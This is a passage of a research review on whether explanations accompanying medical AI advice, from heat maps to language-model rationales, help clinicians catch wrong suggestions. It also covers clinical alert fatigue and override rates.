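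To explain why the lists made no difference, Nagendran and colleagues propose that the bare suggestion may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or that the lists may have been too basic to persuade anyone. They also cite an experiment outside medicine in which an explanation shifted people's answers further than advice alone, but a good explanation shifted them no more than a poor one. People in that experiment seem to have responded to the presence of a reason without judging its quality. The placebo in the antidepressant experiment had no such effect, so this response probably depends on the task.

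#### Where doctors look when the advice is dangerous

The same London group then moved the sepsis task into a mock intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians examine a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and question a nurse played by a researcher. After choosing doses, the physicians saw an AI recommendation and four rationales: a comparison with other doses, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential past cases. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

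Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped the unsafe recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion in 92% of cases. The nurse's scripted attempts to change their minds worked only 5% of the time. The physicians did far better than the radiologists in the mammography experiment, or the 50 general practitioners in a dermatology study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, of whom only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice.

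The unsafe doses were extreme, though, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them unusually easy to reject. The physicians also knew that no one had yet tested the system prospectively on patients.

The rationales seem to have contributed little. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the gaze of the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses had worked. They fixed their eyes on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each rationale received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to detect reliably with so few people. The physicians also did not look more at the monitor or chart after an unsafe recommendation. They had already examined the patient and chosen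 a dose, so they could probably tell from the recommended dose alone that something was wrong.

This evidence is indirect, because every physician saw all four rationales and there was no group without them for comparison. A brief glance might also be enough to use a rationale. But the physicians rated the rationales 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and these ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the rationales, so asking doctors whether a rationale helped is a poor way to find out.

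### Rationales that raised accuracy

Explanations help most clearly when the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays also had an annotation marking where the condition was visible. The annotations improved accuracy by 5.7% among the non-radiologists. The 3.4% improvement among radiologists was not significant, although the annotations seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

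Every diagnosis in the experiment was correct, so the experiment could measure whether doctors followed correct advice more often, but not whether they followed wrong advice more often. A box around a real abnormality helps a doctor see it, and the doctor may then recognize it independently of the advice, but a box around a harmless shadow could be just as persuasive.

A team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested both possibilities with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with help from a simulated AI tool that was right on six and wrong on two. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with text saying the tool had found it similar to the patient's. Both groups saw a rationale, so the experiment shows only which kind worked better.

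When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with a similar case. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with a similar case, a difference that was not significant. Physicians also took less time with boxes. The researchers concluded that boxes increased "simple trust" whether or not the advice was correct. They defined simple trust as how quickly a physician sided with the advice, and also described it as reliance without verification.

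At the experiment's mix of three correct suggestions to one wrong one, overall accuracy still works out higher with boxes (75.5%) than with similar cases (70.5%). On these figures, if all errors do equal harm, boxes would be the better choice whenever the tool was right more than a quarter of the time. A hospital might prefer similar cases if errors made when the tool is wrong were much more dangerous than other errors, or if their small advantage on wrong advice proved larger in a bigger study.

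The benefit of the boxes also depended on the tool's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, they helped radiologists if the tool reported low confidence and other physicians if it reported high confidence. Physicians rated the advice about equally useful with either kind of rationale, so they apparently did not notice that one kind helped them more.

#### Reasons in a dermatologist's own terms

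Chanda and colleagues tried to close the interpretability gap with a skin-cancer tool that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. It looks for recognized signs of melanoma, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The screen lists the signs and outlines where the tool found them. The listed signs are therefore part of how the tool reaches its diagnosis, much as MYCIN's rules were, although a neural network still determines whether each sign is present.

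In a 2024 experiment, 116 clinicians classified skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles, first alone, then with a tool's diagnoses, and finally with its diagnoses and reasons. Balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnoses. Adding the reasons raised it to 73.2%, but this further gain was not significant. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% when the tool gave its reasons, and their trust in the tool rose by 18%.

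Clinicians' agreement with the tool rose from 77.1% to 79.5% of cases. When the tool was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this increase was not statistically significant. The tool's test accuracy suggests that it was wrong on about a fifth of the images. If so, agreement with its correct diagnoses rose by only about 2 points, and the net gain in accuracy would be roughly 0.6 points, close to the 0.9 that Chanda and colleagues measured. The reasons made clinicians more confident but not noticeably better at telling when the tool was wrong.

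Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, got a better result with a revised version of the tool. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose significantly, from 79.9% with the diagnoses alone to 82.7% with reasons added. The revised tool was more accurate and showed only its highest-confidence reason, whereas the earlier version listed every sign it detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also had less to do, since they no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. Any of these changes could explain the better result.

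The order of the phases could also explain some of the 2.8-point gain. The dermatologists judged the same 16 images twice and always saw the reasons the second time. Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians seldom remember individual medical images, but people can do better on a second attempt at a task even if they don't remember the first. A group that saw the diagnoses without reasons both times would have shown how much of the gain came from the reasons.

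Other recent experiments have similar gaps. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians made 200 assessments of real cases, predicting whether treatment would control lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% after they saw a model's prediction with SHAP values, which show how much each input contributed to the prediction. Since the prediction and the SHAP values always appeared together, the prediction alone may have produced the whole gain. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) compared no advice, plain advice and advice with a rationale, but with only eight clinicians.

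### The results together

A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured whether a rationale changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. This mixed result fits the experiments above, although the count gives small and large experiments equal weight, and the review's definition of a rationale included almost anything designers called an explanation.

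| Experiment | Participants and task | Share of advice that was wrong | Effect of rationale with correct advice | Effect of rationale with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour's team (University of Michigan) | 457 hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | Half the cases used a biased model | Accuracy 1.5 points higher with heat maps (standard model) | 2.3 points higher, not significant (biased model) |
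| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians, antidepressants | One in three | Score 0.397 with features, 0.394 without | 0.262 with features, 0.298 without, not significant |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive-care doctors, sepsis doses | No agreed right answer | Fluid dose shifted 85 ml/h with list, 90 without (all advice) | Could not be measured |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists and other physicians, chest X-rays | None | 5.7% better for non-radiologists; 3.4% for radiologists, not significant | Not tested |
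| Johns Hopkins team | 220 physicians, chest X-rays | One in four | Accuracy 92.8% with boxes, 85.3% with similar cases | 23.6% with boxes, 26.1% with similar cases, not significant |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians, melanoma | About one in five | Overall accuracy 73.2% with reasons, 72.3% without, not significant | Agreement with wrong advice 67.9% with reasons, 63.0% without, not significant |
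| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists, melanoma | About one in seven | Overall accuracy 82.7% with reasons, 79.9% without | No separate accuracy figure |

No experiment in the table found that a rationale significantly reduced or increased the harm from wrong advice. The results with feature lists for antidepressants and the dermatologists' greater agreement with wrong diagnoses could be signs that rationales make automation bias worse, but both are also compatible with no effect.

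The experiments are least precise about how clinicians respond to wrong suggestions, which is where precision matters most. Each physician in the Johns Hopkins experiment saw only two wrong suggestions, and each clinician in the antidepressant experiment saw four, divided among four kinds of display. A rationale that helped clinicians catch one more error in twenty would be valuable in a hospital, but these experiments could easily have missed it. They can rule out a large benefit from the heat maps that Jabbour's team used, but not a modest benefit from a better rationale.

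### What vignettes cannot show

Vignettes let researchers give clinicians wrong advice without endangering patients, and compare every decision with a known answer. No hospital would let researchers give doctors treating real patients a model that diagnosed pneumonia based on old age. But vignettes lack several features of real care, and it is often unclear which way their absence biases the results.

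The most obvious difference between these experiments and clinical practice is time pressure. The doctors in the London vignette experiment spent about 80 seconds on each case, with nothing else to attend to, and the mock ward put no pressure on participants to hurry. A nurse with six patients may not read a list of risk factors, so the rationale would have no effect. Or the nurse might assume the alert is sound just because it comes with a list. An experiment with interruptions and a deadline could test this, even without real patients.

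The stakes also differ from those in real care. Participants in the antidepressant experiment received a $20 gift card regardless of how well they prescribed, and no one became ill if they chose badly. With a real patient, a doctor might check the advice more carefully, or might follow it because departing from it would be hard to defend if something went wrong.

A vignette also gives doctors a fixed set of information. At a real bedside, a doctor who doubts a sepsis score can examine the patient again in an hour, order another test or ask a colleague. In the mock ward, junior doctors asked for a senior opinion in 70% of cases, which suggests that doctors in a hospital would often share decisions that they make alone in an experiment. Even the mock ward did not let doctors see how a patient responded to treatment.

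Many of these experiments probably include more wrong advice than a good diagnostic tool would give. In the Nottingham mammography study, the tool was wrong on almost half the cases because the researchers chose cases to include many of its errors. Clinicians who see frequent errors may become suspicious and catch more of them. If errors are rare, clinicians may stop looking for them, and each error could do more harm than the experiments suggest. The patients are also unusual. All the lesions in the 2025 melanoma experiment had been suspicious enough to biopsy, whereas most moles a dermatologist sees are clearly harmless.

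Perhaps the most important thing these experiments leave out is what clinicians learn over months of using a tool. Jacobs and colleagues labeled each recommendation as the product of a different model so that clinicians would not form a general view of the model's accuracy. This made the experiment cleaner, but it removed one of the main ways a rationale could help. A doctor who sees "age" at the top of the list week after week, and later learns which of those patients had pneumonia, might work out that the tool overrates age. An hour-long experiment can't show whether doctors would learn from the list in this way or stop reading it after two weeks.

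## Experiments with rationales written by language models

A language model can explain its advice more fully than a heat map or a list of inputs, because it can state why a finding points to a diagnosis. A clinician could use that explanation to spot a weak step in the reasoning, or could simply be persuaded by it. Many trials of language models in medicine can't separate these effects, because they compare doctors who have a model with doctors who don't. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites one such trial in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, and a later one that found a modest benefit.

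Two larger experiments, both published in 2026, varied the rationale. Radiologists in one were more accurate when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, but primary care physicians in the other improved less with a written rationale than with any other display.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from the Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. A control group of 24 worked without help. The others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats.

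The "standard output" named one diagnosis in about 60 words, with little or no reasoning. The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The chain of thought worked toward a single diagnosis in about 190 words. The researchers left the model's mistakes in and graded the correctness of each diagnosis and each explanation separately. In the table, the ranges for adherence cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

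| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Adherence to correct diagnoses | Adherence to wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five-item differential | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points, not significant | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

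Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), so the true advantage could be large or close to zero.

The list of five diagnoses did badly even though it resembles the way doctors are taught to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. The list also had a weaker first choice. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top, and radiologists mostly chose the top diagnosis even when it was wrong.

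### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions. If so, radiologists who saw the chain of thought should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the standard output. They followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% in the standard-output group. On this measure, the chain of thought compares well only with the list of five.

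The grades for the explanations also count against the claim. Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group agreed with GPT-4's diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was faulty, and 90.8% of the time when both were right. If they had been checking the steps, they should have agreed less often when the reasoning was faulty. Perhaps they recognized the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the text, but then the text wasn't helping them check anything.

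The chain-of-thought group also had better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases. The standard-output group rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses. Assuming a case of average difficulty, replacing one wrong diagnosis with a correct one would add roughly 1 point to a radiologist's overall score if every rejection led to the right answer, and about 4.6 points if none did. The extra correct diagnosis could therefore explain between a seventh and nearly two-thirds of the 7.2-point advantage.

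The study's best evidence that the chain-of-thought format itself helped comes from a regression that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the standard output (coefficient = 0.504, P = 0.016).

Other analyses are less favorable. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was 7.0 points but no longer significant (P = 0.081). After they adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers, it fell to 2.5 points. This adjustment may be too strict, since a chain of thought is longer than a diagnosis alone and the extra text may be the reason it helps.

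The researchers also looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, in both the diagnosis and the explanation. Accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the list of five, 89.6% with the standard output and 77.6% without help. The chain of thought had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues note that this restriction excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. The high scores also left little room for improvement, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit. It does show that the list's apparent failure depended partly on which cases GPT-4 got wrong.

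The chain of thought most likely led radiologists to accept good advice slightly more often, and the advice was also slightly better. Since GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, following it more closely would have raised their accuracy even if they had checked nothing. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so some of the difference may also come from a few strong diagnosticians who happened to be assigned to the chain of thought, as the researchers acknowledge.

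### A written rationale for skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, separated the rationale from the diagnosis more cleanly. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, as Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports. An image classifier made every diagnosis, so the advice did not depend on how the screen explained it. The participants saw one of four displays:

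- the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence
- the same with a heat map
- the same with three similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the same with a short rationale by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the picture and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis in a few bullet points. GPT-4V was therefore justifying another model's answer and could not report how that model had reached it. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they admit may have made the text sound more confident.

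The main medical group, 153 primary care physicians, named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of atopic dermatitis, Lyme disease and other conditions on light and dark skin. The classifier was right on about 79% of the photographs. In a separate, easier task, 623 lay people decided whether moles were melanomas or harmless. The classifier was right on ten of each person's 12 images.

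This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the advice. For physicians, only the first diagnosis they listed counts.

| Display | Physicians, all advice | Lay people, all advice | Lay people, correct advice | Lay people, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +25.8 | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
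| Similar images | +21.0 | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +17.7 | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Ranked by gain, the displays fall in almost exactly the opposite order in the two groups. For physicians, the written rationale produced the smallest gain, 8.1 points below the diagnosis alone, but the interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The shortfall came from cases in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, physicians did about equally well with either display. If the difference is real, the rationale seems to have made physicians more reluctant to accept the diagnosis in general, without helping them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

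The written rationale did have one benefit for physicians. With it, those who were more confident tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (0.08). This could matter because a doctor who knows when a diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Xu and colleagues propose that physicians are wary of language models and therefore think harder when they read a model's reasons, but the experiment did not test this directly.

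### Resilient physicians, or little to lose?

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience and call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall". In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it.

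But before they saw any advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could therefore lower their accuracy by at most about 11 points, and probably less, because the photographs the classifier got wrong may also have been harder for people. In the earlier accuracy formula, h0 was close to zero, so wrong advice could do little measurable damage even if physicians copied it every time. The lay participants started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

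The change in accuracy can't show whether physicians resisted the advice, because a physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another scores zero both times. To find out, one would need to know how often physicians typed in the classifier's wrong diagnosis after seeing it.

Xu and colleagues tried to address the difference in tasks by also giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were more often "deferential", by 6.7 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). People counted as deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct.

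This measure does not distinguish deference from not knowing the answer. Suppose a physician ignores the AI completely and has a 10% chance of correctly diagnosing each difficult photograph. The chance of getting two such photographs wrong is 81%, and for three it is 73%, so the study would usually mislabel this physician as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had lower scores before they saw any advice. People who know less dermatology will misdiagnose more of the cases where the advice was wrong, whether or not they trust the AI.

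The physicians' training could still well have helped them dismiss some bad suggestions, since experts have more knowledge with which to test a reason. But this task was too hard for their performance to provide much evidence of that.

### Lay people and the persuasive paragraph

The lay results are easier to interpret, because the participants had something to lose. The gap between their results with correct and wrong advice was 11.3 points wider when they saw the written rationale than when they saw the diagnosis alone. This difference was statistically significant, but the larger gain from correct advice and the larger loss from wrong advice were not significant separately. The written rationale made people follow the classifier more closely, whether it was right or wrong.

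In one example, the classifier labeled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the label by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This was roughly true of the mole, so a reader who checked the picture would have agreed. According to Xu and colleagues, the rationales rarely described features that were absent from the image, but often cited criteria that the image met only in part. To reject such a reason, a reader has to know how much asymmetry a harmless mole can have.

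Higher-quality explanations didn't help people much more either. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, lay people still gained more from a written rationale than from a heat map or similar images.

Lay people were still most accurate with the written rationale, because the classifier was right so often. On these figures, if all errors did equal harm, showing the rationale would be better than showing the diagnosis alone whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. But missing a melanoma is usually much worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one. Almost all the improvement from AI came from people mistaking fewer harmless moles for melanomas, while their accuracy on actual melanomas hardly changed.

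### Does it matter who goes first?

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice. Half made a diagnosis and then saw the advice. The other half saw the advice with the image from the start, answered, and then reconsidered after the advice disappeared. Both groups answered twice, which kept their effort similar.

Showing the advice first made no significant difference to final accuracy among physicians or lay people, but more participants were classified as deferential when it came first. The increase averaged 8.4 points among lay people. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, which occurred with the written rationale. In Columbia DBMI's account, the lead author says that rationales shown first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians.

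This experiment doesn't establish an anchoring effect for physicians. After adjustment, measured deference rose by 12.1 points among physicians shown the written rationale, but the increase was not statistically significant (interval −4.4 to 28.6). None of the adjusted increases for lay people was significant either. The measure also counts ignorance as deference. An anchoring effect is still plausible, and would fit what psychologists know about first impressions.

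Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterward. These findings are compatible if early advice has more influence. It would then help more when right and do more harm when wrong, so the best order would depend on how often the tool is right and how serious its errors are.

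### Advice that was wrong on purpose

Other experiments show how much a language model's wrong advice can mislead doctors, but none compares advice with and without a rationale. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians had an average diagnostic score of 73%, compared with 85% for the others, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

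*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents in Turkey. The residents read reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report included a language model's estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation of it. About half the estimates were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents rated the findings and chose routine screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy.

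Early-stage residents chose the right course of action in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right, but in 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast radiology, scored 90.7% when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong.

These results are better evidence of resilience than the physicians' results in the dermatology experiment, because the advanced residents could have lost about 90 points and lost almost none. They also recognized the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's figure dropped from 5 out of 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong, while the early-stage residents' confidence dropped only from 4 to 3.

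However, the task may have made the errors easier to see. The residents read descriptions instead of looking at scans. A language model had written each description to fit a diagnosis, and two radiologists had edited them for consistency. Anyone who knows the textbook description of a cancer can easily see that a low risk estimate contradicts it. In the earlier experiment by Dratsch's team, which used real and ambiguous mammograms, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. The size of the difference is also uncertain because there were only ten residents at each level.

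### A copilot during the consultation

Cusacovich and colleagues tested an assistant in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the consultations, a commercial assistant monitored the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief rationales, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. The assistant also used GPT-4o and drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

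Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it (adjusted difference 12.3 points, interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first-choice diagnoses did not improve significantly. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

The study also measured coincidental matches between physicians' diagnoses and the assistant's suggestions, which inflate most adherence figures. The assistant ran in the background during the unassisted consultations, hidden from physicians. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it 56.9% of the time if they could see it and 40.4% if they couldn't. Much of the agreement that would normally look like automation bias was therefore coincidental.

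The rest may also have been coincidence, since the difference was not statistically significant. When the suggestion was correct, physicians matched it in 82% of consultations with the assistant and 64% without it. Seeing a suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 17 points whether it was right or wrong. Agreement with correct suggestions had less room to rise, so physicians may have been somewhat more selective than these figures suggest, but there is no evidence here that the brief rationales let them reliably spot the errors.

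The assistant appeared to help most on the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points, and to do slight harm on the easiest. But the researchers ranked the cases by how well the unassisted physicians had scored on them. Cases on which those physicians scored unusually low or high by chance would be ranked as harder or easier than they were, which exaggerates both the benefit on the hardest cases and the harm on the easiest.

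### Why the results differ

The experiments asked different questions, and only two of them varied the rationale.

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the advice | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | GPT-4 | 20–35%, depending on format | Different kinds of rationale, and no advice |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians, 320 students, 623 lay people | Image classifier, with rationales by GPT-4V | About 21% (17% for lay people) | Different kinds of rationale, and no advice |
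| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | ChatGPT-4o | Half, in one of two groups | Altered and unaltered advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 radiology residents | GPT-4 Turbo | About half | Correct and wrong advice |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family physicians | GPT-4o | About 38% | The whole tool, and no tool |

The two large experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. The radiologists' advantage with a chain of thought could be as small as 0.3 points, and the primary care physicians' apparent disadvantage with a written rationale could be an advantage of up to 4.4 points. The data are consistent with a small benefit in both settings, but also with a real difference between them.

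If there is a real difference, the format is one likely reason. The radiologists read a long argument from the diagnosing model that tied the patient's history and scan to its diagnosis, while the physicians read a few bullet points that GPT-4V wrote to justify a classifier's label. Asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought also improved its diagnoses, whereas the bullet points could not improve the classifier's. A hospital that turns on step-by-step reasoning may therefore get better advice even if its doctors never see the reasoning.

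Expertise seems to matter mainly when it covers the type of case being judged. The radiologists and advanced residents were working in their own fields. The primary care physicians were looking at photographs of conditions they could seldom name, without the patients' histories. A reason such as "scaly patches with a raised border" is useful to a doctor who knows which diseases look like that, but other doctors, like lay people, have to take it on trust along with the advice itself. A senior physician could be in that position whenever a patient's problem falls outside their specialty, which is also when they would most want advice.

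Errors planted by researchers tend to conflict with clear evidence in the case, while a model's own errors are more likely where the evidence is misleading. The model's rationale can then cite real findings, as GPT-4V's did with the asymmetrical mole. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overestimate how often skilled clinicians would catch a model's own errors. Frequent errors may also have made participants more alert to mistakes, as in the earlier experiments.

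All the language models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones make fewer diagnostic mistakes. By the earlier arithmetic, a rationale that merely persuades becomes more valuable on average as the advice improves. But the remaining errors would probably be in harder cases, and a stronger model can defend them more convincingly. Results from GPT-4 don't show which effect is larger.

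## Alerts and advice in working hospitals and clinics

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, who have agreed to look at the screen, clinicians in a hospital receive advice while they are busy with something else. A rationale can help only if they read it. Decision support improves care on average, but not by much. NHS SPS's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* summarizes a meta-analysis of 108 studies, most of which found small or moderate improvements in the care that the tools targeted. The effect is probably modest partly because clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they receive.

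### How alert fatigue develops

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 20 of them have. Its alert has a sensitivity of 80%, so it fires for 16 of the 20. It has a specificity of 90%, so it stays silent for 90% of the other 980 patients but fires for the remaining 98. Of the 114 alerts, only 16 are right, or 14%. This share is the alert's positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

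The PPV is low mainly because the condition is rare. If 10% of patients had it, the same alert would have a PPV of 47%. Catching every case would raise the PPV only from 14% to 17%, whereas a specificity of 95% would raise it to 25%.

Repeated alerts add to the burden on staff. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes. They set the alert threshold at each of four American health systems so that the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis. But a patient can stay above the threshold for hours and trigger many alerts, and staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would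 greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the rest would still be false.

The clinician then learns to dismiss alerts by habit. In the example, someone who closed all 114 alerts unread would be right 98 times and would save time on every one. They would be wrong about the other 16 patients, and may never find out who those patients were. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

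Clinicians who tire of one type of alert may also respond less to other types, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018). Hospital staff who are tired of other alerts may therefore respond less to a good sepsis tool, even if it gives a clear rationale.

A rationale might help clinicians recognize false alarms more quickly, but only while they are still reading the alerts.

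### How often clinicians override alerts

Most of the data on overrides concern medication alerts, which warn about allergies, interactions, duplicate drugs and unusual doses. Override rates vary widely but are usually high. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large academic medical centers where the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

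*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) counted about 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients produced 323 alerts. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%.

Clinicians do not override alerts entirely by reflex, however. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) reports that clinicians in an academic emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. They overrode 57.1% for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill, and senior doctors had a lower override rate than residents. The pattern suggests that doctors pay somewhat more attention when more is at stake, although different patients may also trigger different alerts.

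A high override rate does not by itself show that clinicians are making mistakes, since perfect clinicians in the worked example would override 86% of alerts. Reviewers have to check the patients' records to decide whether each override was justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert, a range too wide for an average to mean much.

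At the Saudi hospitals, reviewers judged overrides of drug-allergy alerts inappropriate more often than overrides of any other type. A mistake with these alerts can cause anything from hives to anaphylactic shock. They may have been lost among the many warnings about duplicate drugs, which are often harmless.

The most direct remedy is to send fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical center where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later classified 92% of these as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria. This cut alerts by 75% and made the system more acceptable to clinicians, without the hospital needing to explain the alerts better.

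### Do tools that give reasons work better?

Two reviews looked for the features that successful decision-support systems tend to share, counting a system as successful if it significantly improved care. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) covered 70 randomized trials and recorded which of 15 features each system had. Two of these features were justifying advice with reasoning and justifying it with research evidence. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 162 trials in a similar way.

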